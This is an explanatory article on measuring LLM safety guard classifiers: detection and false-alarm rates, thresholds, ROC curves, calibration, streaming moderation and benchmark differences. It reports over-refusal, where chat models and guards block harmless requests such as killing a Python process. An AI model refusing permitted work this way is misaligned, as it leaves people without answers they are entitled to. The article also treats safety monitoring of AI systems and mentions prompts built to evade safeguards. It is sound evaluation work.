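# Detection and false alarms in LLM safety guardrails, and what streaming changes

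## What a guard classifier does and how it can be wrong

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, and chat services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. Some requests and some replies could help a person do harm. Developers train their models to decline such requests, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that this training is not robust enough to rely on alone. Many services therefore add a guard classifier, or guard, which is a model that scores text as safe or unsafe under a policy, the operator's list of what is not allowed. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a guard that Meta released in December 2023, with a policy of six categories that include violence and hate, illegal weapons, self-harm and criminal planning. When a guard flags a text, or marks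 it as unsafe, the operator decides what to do, such as blocking the text, sending it to a human reviewer or acting against the account.

A guard can check the user's prompt, the chat model's response, or both. Checking the prompt allows the guard to stop the exchange before the chat model writes anything. Inan and colleagues treated the two checks as separate tasks, reasoning that users mostly ask for information and chat models mostly supply it. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chat model advises stealing one from the zoo. The question is harmless, so a guard that checked only the prompt would have no reason to stop the exchange.

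A more ordinary case shows why classification is hard. Suppose a user asks a chat model which household cleaners should never be mixed. The model replies that bleach must be kept away from ammonia-based products because the two give off a toxic gas, and that anyone who has mixed them by accident should get into fresh air. The label on a bottle of bleach says roughly the same. But instructions for causing harm would also name these two common products and the gas they produce. A guard on the response has to tell the warning from such instructions by what the text tells the reader to do, since words like "bleach" and "toxic gas" would appear in both.

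The documentation for OpenAI's moderation models warns that a refusal or other safety-minded reply can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. Kramár and colleagues chose computer attacks as their test domain partly because malicious prompts there look so much like requests from security professionals. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes generating matched pairs of training prompts, such as one about making a bomb and one about making a cake, so that the guard would not learn to treat "make" as a sign of danger.

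### Scores, thresholds and kinds of guard

Most guards produce a score, usually between 0 and 1, where a higher number means greater confidence that the text breaks the policy. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every text that scores above it. If the answer about cleaners scores 0.62, the system flags it at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text, so the choice depends on how serious each kind of error is for the operator.

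Products differ in how much they expose of their scores and thresholds. OpenAI's moderation models return a true-or-false flag and a score for each category, so developers can accept the flag or apply their own rule to the scores. Alibaba AAIG's *PGuard* (2026) uses a separate threshold for each risk category, with different thresholds for user queries and responses. Qwen3Guard's generative version writes one of three labels (safe, controversial or unsafe), and the operator decides whether "controversial" counts as a flag, which amounts to a threshold with only two settings.

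Guards come in three main families:

- Fine-tuned language models are LLMs that developers have trained further on labelled examples; Llama Guard, for instance, takes in the policy and the conversation and writes "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word serves as the score.
- Small heads, often called probes, are light classifiers that run on the chat model's own internal states, the numbers it computes anyway while it processes text, which is why *PGuard* could report an added cost of only 0.82% to 2.26% on a model with more than a hundred billion parameters.
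- General-purpose models can act as guards without special training if the operator prompts them with instructions and the text to judge, though Kramár and colleagues note that checking every exchange with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service.

A prompted model does not always have a threshold that the operator can adjust. The one that Kramár and colleagues used returned only a decision. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, recovered a score from several such models by asking them to choose between two lettered options and reading the probability of each letter. One commercial model in the comparison did not expose those probabilities, so only its verdict and self-reported confidence were available.

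### Four outcomes and five rates

Under a given policy, a text is either harmful or harmless, and a guard either flags it or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. Flagging the safety advice about bleach is a false positive, or false alarm, and letting it through is a true negative, or correct pass. If another answer coaches a user in gassing a room, flagging it is a true positive, or hit, and failing to flag it is a false negative, or miss.

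Hu gives a real example of each error, both from general-purpose models prompted to moderate. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a harmless sentence on a sensitive subject, in which a person described coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. OLMo-2-7B passed a statement that public schools should not admit disabled children, which is harmful but contains no slurs or other alarming words.

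To illustrate the rates, suppose a guard checks 1,000 answers about household cleaners, 100 of which are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 80 hits | 20 misses | 100 |
| Harmless answers | 45 false alarms | 855 correct passes | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Papers also call it recall or the true-positive rate. The miss rate is the remainder, 20%. The false-positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the share of harmless items that the guard flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, here 10%.

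The false-positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the probability that a guard flags content that is harmless, which Hu writes as Pr(flag | benign). It can be mistaken for the share of flags that are wrong, which is Pr(benign | flag), or one minus the precision. In the table, the false-positive rate is 5%, but 36% of the flags are wrong (45 out of 125).

What connects them is the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-positive rate, then

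precision = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

Suppose the same guard now checks 10,000 answers, and again 100 of them are harmful, so the base rate falls from 10% to 1%. It still catches 80 of the harmful answers, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which makes 495 false alarms. Precision drops to about 14% because the guard checks far more harmless answers, even though it distinguishes them from harmful ones as well as before.

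Precision can also look high because most of the test prompts are harmful. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 99.03% precision, 96.70% recall and a 9.05% false-positive rate for a guard called LR-Guard. Fewer than one in a hundred of its flags were wrong, yet it flagged about one in eleven harmless prompts. By the formula, these three figures imply that about 90% of the test prompts were harmful. (A set of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, with 1,934 hits and 19 false alarms, would reproduce them.) If only one prompt in a hundred were harmful, with the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be about 10%. Precision reported without the base rate is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a service will produce.

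The detection rate and the false-positive rate do not change with the base rate in this way, as long as the harmful and harmless items stay similar in kind. But they are useful only as a pair, because a guard can detect all harmful text by flagging everything, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing. Real models can lean heavily either way. On sets with about equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, Hu found that Llama-3.1-8B missed only 8% of the harmful content but flagged 85% of the harmless content, while OLMo-2-7B flagged only about 10% of the harmless content but missed 54% of the harmful content. All four purpose-built guards in the comparison had false-alarm rates below the general-purpose models' average of 32.9%, but two of them still missed much of the harmful content. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four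 types of harm.

Some test sets can measure only the detection rate or only the false-positive rate. HarmBench, a common set of attack prompts, contains no harmless ones, so the false-positive rate would have a denominator of zero, and *ExpGuard* (2026) lists it as undefined. A set of harmless prompts can measure the false-positive rate but not how many harmful prompts a guard catches. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the guard WildGuard correctly classified 77.03% of harmless prompts that contained alarming phrases, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. The rest were false alarms, so the false-positive rate on that set was about 23%.

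### Guard false positives and model refusals

When a user asks about cleaners and gets no answer, the chat model may have refused, saying that it cannot help with dangerous chemicals, or it may have written a good answer that the guard flagged and the service withheld. Both look to the user like over-refusal, which means that the service declined or blocked a request its policy allows, but only the withheld answer is a false positive of the guard.

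Research papers use "over-refusal" both for chat models that refuse harmless requests and for guards that flag them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) is about chat models that become overcautious in training. As developers push a model to reject more toxic prompts, it also starts to reject questions like "How to kill a python process", where Python is a programming language. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) also uses the example of killing a computer process, but it counts the errors of a guard, Arbiter, which flagged 4.80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set built around innocent requests with harmful-sounding words. "Over-refusal" figures from such papers therefore measure different components of a system.

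Guard blocks and chat model refusals need different fixes. Raising the guard's threshold may not change how often the chat model declines, and retraining the chat model to decline less often does not make the guard more likely to allow a given answer. Developers can sometimes tell the two apart from the system's output. According to Anthropic's programming guide *Handle streaming refusals*, a response that a classifier cuts off has the stop reason "refusal", whereas a refusal that the model writes arrives as ordinary text. Qwen3Guard's generative version reports whether a response is safe and, on a separate line, whether it is a refusal.

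The two can happen in the same exchange. If the chat model refuses to explain how to produce a toxic gas and adds a sentence on why the gas is dangerous, the guard may flag the refusal.

### Responses that appear as the model writes them

The guard described above checks a complete answer, but chat models generate answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the prompt and the text already written. The part of a response written so far is its prefix. Because a long answer takes time to finish, services commonly stream it, sending text to the user's screen while the model is still writing. *PGuard* observes that a decision after the last token cannot undo what the user has already seen, so a guard built for complete text acts too late for a streamed answer. According to OpenAI's *Streaming API responses*, its moderation scores also arrive only once the full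 output is available.

To act in time, a guard has to judge unfinished text, whether the service shows each piece at once or holds it back briefly for checking. In the formal definition given by *FreoStream* (2026), the guard receives the user's query and all the tokens written up to step *t*, and returns a judgement (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block). It cannot see later tokens, which may determine whether the text is safe. For example, "Bleach and ammonia together give off a toxic gas" could continue with "so never use them in the same bucket" or with advice on where to release the gas. *SentGuard* (2026) attributes unstable decisions and frequent false positives in guards that check every token to such fragments, and proposes waiting for the end of each sentence. That would not help in this example if the model ended the sentence after "gas".

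## Choosing a threshold: detection against false alarms

A single threshold sets both the detection rate and the false-positive rate, so an operator has to choose them as a pair. Suppose a guard scores five harmful and ten harmless answers about household cleaners. The harmful answers score 0.97, 0.91, 0.74, 0.58 and 0.33. Among the harmless ones, a summary of a news story about a chlorine accident scores 0.81, the advice about bleach and ammonia scores 0.62, another answer scores 0.40, and the rest score below 0.3. Each threshold gives a pair of rates, called an operating point.

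| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40% (2 of 5) | 0% (0 of 10) |
| 0.7 | 60% (3 of 5) | 10% (1 of 10) |
| 0.5 | 80% (4 of 5) | 20% (2 of 10) |
| 0.3 | 100% (5 of 5) | 30% (3 of 10) |

### The ROC curve

Plotting these pairs, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis, gives the guard's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Provost and Fawcett write in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that the method comes from signal detection theory and is common in medical diagnosis. A guard that flags nothing is at the bottom left corner of the graph, one that flags everything is at the top right, and a perfect guard is at the top left. A guard that guesses at random lies on the diagonal from bottom left to top right.

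Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the curve but doesn't change the curve itself, which depends only on how the guard ranks the items. In the example, no threshold catches all five harmful answers with only one false alarm, because the bleach advice scores higher than two of them. A developer would have to improve the guard so that it ranked those two answers above the advice. When a developer reports that a new version raises fewer false alarms, the guard may be better or the threshold may only be higher, and the false-positive rate alone is not enough to tell which.

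An operator can also move the operating point by accident. A general-purpose model that acts as a guard usually picks the more probable verdict, and small changes to its instructions can shift those probabilities. Hu asked Gemma-2-9B to judge the same prompts again after swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On prompts from the WildGuard test set, its false-positive rate fell from 25% to 6% and its miss rate rose from 12% to 30%, much as if someone had raised a threshold.

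Two guards' curves can cross, so that one is better when the operator tolerates many false alarms and the other when the operator tolerates few. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found such a case in *Reasoning's Razor*. They trained Llama-3-8B to classify text as safe or unsafe, and ran it with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning made it more accurate overall. At the default threshold of 0.5, the reasoning version detected 76.9% of unsafe text across nine test sets, with a false-positive rate of 15.3%. But when the researchers raised the threshold until it flagged at most 1% of safe text, it detected 13.8% of unsafe text, while the version that answered directly detected 40.0%.

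The fall occurs because the model tends to grow more certain as it reasons, even when it is wrong. In one example, the probability it gave to "unsafe" for a harmless message rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. False alarms like this are among the highest scores, so a stricter threshold cannot remove them without also removing most of the correct flags.

### What each error costs

To choose a point on the curve, an operator needs to know how bad each error is and how often harmful text occurs. Let *b* be the base rate, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-positive rate, as before. Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *A* the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per item is

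cost = *bM*(1 − *D*) + (1 − *b*)*AF*.

The left-hand term is the share of all items that are harmful and that the guard misses, multiplied by the loss from each miss. The right-hand term is the share of all items that are harmless and that the guard flags, multiplied by the loss from each false alarm.

Now suppose the operator lowers the threshold slightly, so that *D* rises by a small amount Δ*D* and *F* by Δ*F*. This saves *bM*Δ*D* in misses and adds (1 − *b*)*A*Δ*F* in false alarms. The change is worth making as long as

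Δ*D*/Δ*F* > (1 − *b*)*A* / (*bM*).

The ratio on the left is the slope of the ROC curve. A typical curve climbs steeply at first, when the guard flags only the most obvious cases, and then flattens. The threshold that minimizes expected loss is where the slope has fallen to the value on the right.

In Provost and Fawcett's example, harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by five to one. If the two errors are equally bad, the critical slope is 5, so the operator should accept another percentage point of false positives only if detection rises by at least five points. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the slope is one fifth, and the operator should set a much lower threshold.

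Harmful text is usually rare in chat traffic. At a base rate of 0.1%, the critical slope is 999 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. One more percentage point of false positives would have to raise detection by 999 points, which is impossible, so the operator should flag almost nothing. The slope falls to 1 only when a miss is about a thousand times as bad as a false alarm.

The right threshold also depends on what happens after a flag, even when the guard and the traffic stay the same. A needless warning harms the user less than a missing answer does, so a warning can use a lower threshold. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that predicts which questions to a clinical LLM will get a poor response. The paper sets a high threshold for withholding the response, and reports a precision of 0.88 with only three false positives in the test set. For showing a warning,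 it sets a low threshold, which catches 94% to 99% of the poor responses but raises many more false alarms.

Few operators can put a number on *M* or *A*. A common alternative is to set a maximum false-positive rate and choose the guard that detects the most within it, which Provost and Fawcett call the Neyman-Pearson criterion. This limit replaces explicit values for *M* and *A*, but setting it at 1% instead of 0.1% still implies a view about how many false alarms a catch is worth.

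### When harmful text is rare

Suppose a service produces one million responses, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. A guard with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% catches 950 of them. It also raises false alarms on 5% of the 999,000 harmless responses, or 49,950. Precision is therefore 950 out of 50,900, or about 1.9%. If the operator could lower the false-positive rate to 0.05% without reducing detection, false alarms would fall to about 500 and precision would rise to about 66%.

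The formula for precision in the previous section can be rearranged to show why the false-positive rate matters so much here:

correct flags / false alarms = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *D*/*F*.

A guard that already detects 95% of harmful text can raise *D* by at most five percentage points, which barely changes the ratio. *F* can change far more proportionally, and dividing it by 100 multiplies the ratio by 100.

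*HALLMARK* (2026) reports the same effect in LLMs that check whether a paper's citations are real. It calculates that if 2% of citations are false, GPT-5.1 would have a precision of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 citations it flagged would be genuine. The base rate doesn't change the ranking of tools by precision, because that ranking depends only on *D*/*F*. It can change a ranking by the weighted total of misses and false alarms, because it affects how much each kind of error counts.

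A guard with low precision can still be useful. Without a guard, the average loss is *bM* per item, because every harmful response gets through. The guard with 95% detection and 5% false positives reduces the average loss if a miss is more than about 53 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true for instructions for making a weapon, but probably not for mild profanity, which is a reason to set a separate threshold for each category of harm.

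### Four guards on the same items

Published guards are hard to compare when each developer tests on different data, so Hu built the Safety-Flag benchmark to test models on identical items. It draws 198 to 200 items, about half of them harmful, from each of seven existing test sets and reduces every label to "flag" or "do not flag". The sets include harmful exchanges with chatbots, innocent requests with alarming words, prompts written to get around safeguards, and statements about minority groups. For the four purpose-built guards, Hu left out the set on everyday moral judgements because it falls outside what such guards are meant to detect. That leaves roughly 600 harmful and 600 harmless items.

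| Guard | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Overlap between training and test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | None noted |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | One of six sets |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | None noted |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | One of six sets |

WildGuard misses less harmful content than Aegis and raises fewer false alarms, so it is the better choice however the two errors are weighted. This holds only for the guards as their developers ship them, because each row gives a single operating point rather than a whole curve. Each guard also had an advantage on the test set that shares its name, because its training data overlap with that set.

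Whether WildGuard or Llama Guard 3 is the better guard depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In a million responses, of which 0.1% are harmful, WildGuard would miss 109 harmful responses and raise about 131,000 false alarms, while Llama Guard 3 would miss 345 and raise about 48,000. WildGuard would therefore catch 236 more harmful responses but raise about 83,000 more false alarms, or about 350 for each additional catch. It is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 350 times as bad as a false alarm.

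The break-even ratio is sensitive to both the base rate and the overlap. If 5% of responses were harmful, it would drop to about 7. If familiar test data had lowered WildGuard's miss rate by five points, the ratio at a base rate of 0.1% would rise to about 450.

ShieldGemma has the lowest false-positive rate of the four, so none of the others beats it on both errors. On these figures, though, it is never the best choice, however an operator weighs missed harmful text against false alarms. An operator could run Llama Guard 3 on a random 79% of responses and let the rest through unchecked. This would match ShieldGemma's false-positive rate of 3.8% and detect about 52% of harmful text, against ShieldGemma's 50%. Provost and Fawcett give the general rule that an operating point can be the best choice for some weighting of the two errors only if it lies on the convex hull, the outer boundary of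 all the available points. ShieldGemma falls just inside that boundary, but the gap of two percentage points is too small to be sure of with this many items.

At a base rate of 0.1%, the cheapest option on these figures changes as misses become more serious:

- If a miss costs less than about 73 times as much as a false alarm, having no guard is cheapest.
- From there up to about 350 times, Llama Guard 3 is cheapest.
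- From about 350 to about 8,000 times, WildGuard is cheapest.
- Beyond that, flagging everything would be cheapest, which in practice means not offering the service.

Hu makes a similar comparison among the general-purpose models and finds OLMo-2-7B preferable when no more than 5% of content is harmful, unless misses carry a heavy penalty. The comparison omits the option of flagging nothing. If 5% of content is harmful and misses and false alarms carry equal penalties, Hu's formula gives an average penalty of 0.12 per item for OLMo-2-7B and 0.05 for no moderator. Equal penalties are hard to defend for rare, serious harm, since they imply that nobody should look for it.

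### Calibration

The cost rule also applies to individual items. If *p* is the probability that an item is harmful, letting it through has an expected cost of *pM*, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*. Flagging has the lower expected cost when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *M*). For example, if a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the operator should flag any item with more than a 1% chance of being harmful.

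This works only if the guard's scores are true probabilities. A calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right, so it is correct on 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how far nine guards fall short of this, using the expected calibration error. They grouped verdicts into bins by confidence, then averaged the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of verdicts.

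The guards were mostly overconfident. Llama Guard, WildGuard and others gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge), and Liu and colleagues regard anything above 10% as poor. On prompts designed to get around safeguards, WildGuard classified well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%.

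Temperature scaling is a simple correction. It converts each score to log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), divides by a constant *T* called the temperature, and converts back. The developer chooses the *T* that best fits a set of labelled examples. With *T* = 6, a score of 0.98 becomes about 0.66 and a score of 0.90 becomes about 0.59.

Hu fitted a temperature for each of six general-purpose models. The values ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and any value above 1 means the model was overconfident. Temperature scaling cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. For Gemma-2-9B, the error fell from 0.169 to 0.037. The choice of method is less clear for purpose-built guards. Liu and colleagues found temperature scaling more useful for responses but preferred contextual calibration for prompts.

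Temperature scaling keeps items in the same order by score, so it does not change the ROC curve or make a guard better at telling harmful from harmless text. Scores above 0.5 stay above 0.5, so verdicts at that threshold do not change. An operator who uses another threshold has to convert it to keep the same verdicts. With *T* = 6, a guard that kept a threshold of 0.9 would stop flagging text that had scored 0.98.

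Good calibration also doesn't mean that a guard is good at detecting harmful content. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models that Hu ranked, but it missed more than half of the harmful content.

Scores also overstate the probability of harm when the calibration examples contain far more harmful text than real traffic. Suppose a guard is calibrated on a balanced set, where there are nine harmful items for every harmless one at a score of 0.9. In traffic with a base rate of 0.1%, harmless items are 999 times as common as harmful ones, so there would be nine harmful items for every 999 harmless ones at that score. A score of 0.9 would then mean a probability of just under 1%. The operator needs a reasonable estimate of the base rate to adjust the scores before applying the cost rule.

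### Sending uncertain items to people

Some operators use the guard's verdict in clear cases and send uncertain ones to human reviewers. This helps if the guard's mistakes are concentrated among its least confident verdicts. To test this, Hu ranked each general-purpose model's verdicts by confidence, removed the least confident half, and measured the error rate on the rest.

Removing the half of the items on which each model was least confident cut the error rate from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B. OLMo-2-7B improved only from 32.2% to 24.7%, because its wrong verdicts often had high confidence. Removing half of the items at random would have left the error rates unchanged on average, so confidence was at least somewhat related to correctness in all three models. Temperature scaling cannot strengthen that relationship, because it keeps the verdicts in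 the same order of confidence.

Reviewing half of all items is far too much work for a service with millions of responses. Removing only the least confident fifth brought Qwen2.5-32B down to 7.3%, but Gemma-2-9B only to 12.6%. These gains come from test sets in which half the items are harmful, and they assume that reviewers make no mistakes.

Reviewing only the responses that the guard flags takes less work. In the example of one million responses, reviewers would read 50,900 flagged responses to find 950 harmful ones, or about 54 for each harmful one. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, they would read about 1,450. This review removes false alarms but doesn't catch the 50 harmful responses that the guard missed.

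### What the summary figures hide

Researchers often summarize a guard's performance with one number. The simplest is accuracy, the share of items it classifies correctly. Provost and Fawcett point out that if harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, a classifier that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate. The guard with 95% detection and 5% false positives would be only 95% accurate on the same traffic.

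F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It is high only when both are high. Because precision depends on the base rate, so does F1. For a guard with 90% detection and 5% false positives, it changes as follows:

| Base rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 0.92 |
| 5% | 48.6% | 0.63 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.03 |

The guard is the same in every row. An operator therefore cannot predict how it will perform in service from an F1 of 0.92 on a balanced test set, and cannot compare F1 scores from test sets with different shares of harmful items.

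F1 also doesn't show which kind of error a guard makes. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on matched pairs of harmful and harmless texts from eight fields. In finance, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 0.646 and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail had 0.641. But Llama Guard 2 detected 82.8% of the harmful texts and Bedrock only 53.0%, so Llama Guard 2 must have raised many more false alarms to score about the same. Flagging every text in a balanced set gives an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than 13 of the 19 guards achieved in finance.

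The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarizes performance across all thresholds and does not depend on the base rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In the example of fifteen answers, the harmful answer scores higher in 44 of the 50 possible pairs, so the area is 0.88. A perfect ranking would give 1, and guessing would give 0.5.

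The weakness of the area is that most of it comes from false-positive rates that no operator would accept. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared it with the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Guard | Area under the ROC curve | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 0.998 | 99.6% |
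| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.939 | 30.4% |

ShieldGemma would miss about 70% of harmful prompts at that limit, even though its area of 0.939 looks close to perfect. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 did much better here than in Safety-Flag. The harmful prompts here were mostly short, direct requests, and the choice of test items can change a guard's rates this much.

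Another measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. *TWGuard* (2026) uses it to compare a guard before and after further training. Like F1, this area depends on the base rate. Kang and colleagues avoided the measure because scores are not available for several commercial guards and because nobody has shown that the other guards' scores are calibrated. The missing scores are a real obstacle, but calibration matters less because the area depends on the order of the scores, not on whether they are true probabilities.

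More researchers now report the detection rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, which is closest to the decision an operator faces. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), which describes Meta's tools for protecting AI agents, gives detection at 1% false positives alongside the area under the curve. It also compares detectors of malicious instructions by setting each one's threshold so that false alarms reduce the agent's ability to complete tasks by 3%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) required its monitors of AI agents to detect at least 80% of cases at false-positive limits of both 5% and 10%. On one dataset, a monitor with an area under the curve of 0.957 failed because it detected only 64% of cases at the 5% limit and 74% at the 10% limit.

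This measure needs fine-grained scores, which some guards cannot produce. When Chegini and colleagues had a model state its confidence from 0 to 100, its detection rate at 1% false positives was zero on several test sets, probably because the model used too few distinct numbers to allow a precise threshold.

A threshold chosen to meet a false-positive limit on one sample may also exceed that limit on another. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a threshold meant to allow 10% false positives produced 11.4% on new data. Leaving a safety margin avoids this but lowers the detection rate. With such a margin, one monitor with a 5% false-positive limit flagged only about 2% of harmless requests and caught 71% of harmful ones.

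Measuring a low false-positive rate also takes a lot of harmless text. Llorente-Saguer used 750 harmless prompts, so the 1% threshold depended on the seven or eight that scored highest. A guard with a false-positive rate of 0.05%, which gave 66% precision in the example of one million responses, would on average flag fewer than one of those 750 prompts. To be 95% confident that a guard's rate is below 0.05%, a tester would have to run it on about 6,000 harmless items without a false alarm.

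## How the choice of benchmark changes the reported rates

The same guard, WildGuard, had a false-positive rate of 13.1% in Safety-Flag but about 23% on harmless prompts with alarming phrases. Benchmarks differ in their policies, harmless items, label accuracy, size and similarity to the guard's training data. Any of these can change a reported rate by more than the gap between two competing guards.

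### Policies that disagree

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* suggests that benchmarks take two approaches to labelling prompts, which it calls "trust-but-verify" and "prevent-at-source". Suppose a user asks which household cleaners give off a toxic gas when mixed, without saying why. Annotators taking the first approach might label the prompt harmless because they expect the chat model to answer with a warning, while those taking the second might label it harmful because they would rather stop the exchange early.

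Qwen3Guard labels some items "controversial", which strict mode counts as unsafe and loose mode counts as safe. To create the label, the developers split their training data in half and trained a strict model and a loose model on each half. They then ran each pair on the other half and marked an item as controversial when the two verdicts differed. The label therefore doesn't necessarily mark the items on which people disagree.

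The table shows F1 scores, in percent, on English prompts for the 8B generative version and PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, a guard from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the research institute Ai2.

| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard, strict | Qwen3Guard, loose | PolyGuard-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
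| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 |

The technical report gives Qwen3Guard an average of 90.0, the highest in its comparison. According to the table's caption, that average uses the better mode for each benchmark. When either mode is used for every benchmark, the average is about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's.

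An operator cannot choose the mode this way. Researchers can compare the modes on a benchmark because every item already has a label, but an operator's traffic has no labels and does not arrive sorted into requests like those in ToxicChat and requests like those in Aegis. The operator can instead label a sample of its own traffic under its own policy, choose one mode, and measure that mode on a fresh sample.

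The third label did not improve the average when the mode stayed fixed. In a test with the 4B model, the two-label version averaged 85.8 across the seven benchmarks, while the three-label version averaged 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode. The three-label version reached 89.4 only when the better mode was chosen separately for each benchmark.

Base rates may explain part of the reversal between ToxicChat and Aegis. In the versions that *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) describes, 362 of 2,853 ToxicChat prompts are harmful (13%), compared with 233 of 359 Aegis prompts (65%). A hypothetical guard might detect 95% of harmful prompts with a 15% false positive rate in strict mode, and 80% with a 3% false positive rate in loose mode. If these rates were the same on both sets, loose mode would have the higher F1 on ToxicChat (80, versus 64 for strict mode), but strict mode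 would have the higher F1 on Aegis (94, versus 88 for loose mode).

But base rates cannot explain all of the difference. At fixed error rates, F1 rises with the share of harmful items, so loose mode should score higher on Aegis, which has the larger share, than on ToxicChat. It scores lower, 76.0 against 82.8, so its error rates must differ between the two sets. A likely reason is that Aegis labels borderline prompts "needs caution", and *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* counts those prompts as harmful.

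Policy matters less for responses because judging them requires less guessing about what will happen next. The 8B model's reported average on English responses is 83.9, compared with 83.6 for strict mode alone and 82.4 for loose mode alone.

A benchmark built around one developer's policy can also change a comparison. Qwen's average for Chinese prompts includes an in-house set on politically sensitive topics, where Qwen3Guard 8B scores 88.6 and PolyGuard scores 48.3. Including that set raises Qwen3Guard's average lead over PolyGuard from 5 points to 17. A service with the same rules on political content may want the set in the average, but it is of little use to other services.

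Papers can use the same benchmark name for different tests. *FanarGuard* (2025) and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* both give F1 scores for Llama Guard 3 8B on five response benchmarks. Four of the scores agree to within about two points, but on SafeRLHF, *FanarGuard* reports 89 and the Qwen report gives 45.2. The two teams probably used different subsets of SafeRLHF or converted its labels differently. According to *AprielGuard* (2025), SafeRLHF grades harm at three levels of severity, so teams can draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places.

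Inan and colleagues handled differing policies by adding a short description of each benchmark's categories to Llama Guard's prompt. An operator can do something similar before it has any labelled traffic, because it already has a written policy.

### Which harmless items the test contains

The false-positive rate is an average over the harmless items in a test, so it depends on how many of them look dangerous. Benchmarks draw their harmless items from ordinary requests, contrast sets and real traffic.

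A contrast set consists of harmless items that resemble harmful ones. The best known, XSTest, has 450 prompts. *RSafe* (2025) describes 200 of them as unsafe counterparts made with minimal changes, which leaves 250 harmless ones. OR-Bench uses language models to write harmless prompts that seem toxic, so it can be much larger. XSTest-Resp adds model responses to the XSTest prompts, so researchers can test guards on responses as well as prompts.

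The harmless half of Kang and colleagues' POLY-GUARD benchmark is a newer contrast set. They had a model write text that broke a specific rule, then make the smallest edit that would give the text a harmless purpose, such as education or satire. They also told the model that the edited text should still challenge moderation systems.

A contrast set can show whether a guard relies too much on alarming words, and it can reveal differences between guards that ordinary requests would not. But it cannot predict how many harmless requests a service will block. Suppose a share *h* of a service's harmless traffic resembles the contrast set. Then

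overall false-positive rate = *h* × (rate on the contrast set) + (1 − *h*) × (rate on ordinary requests).

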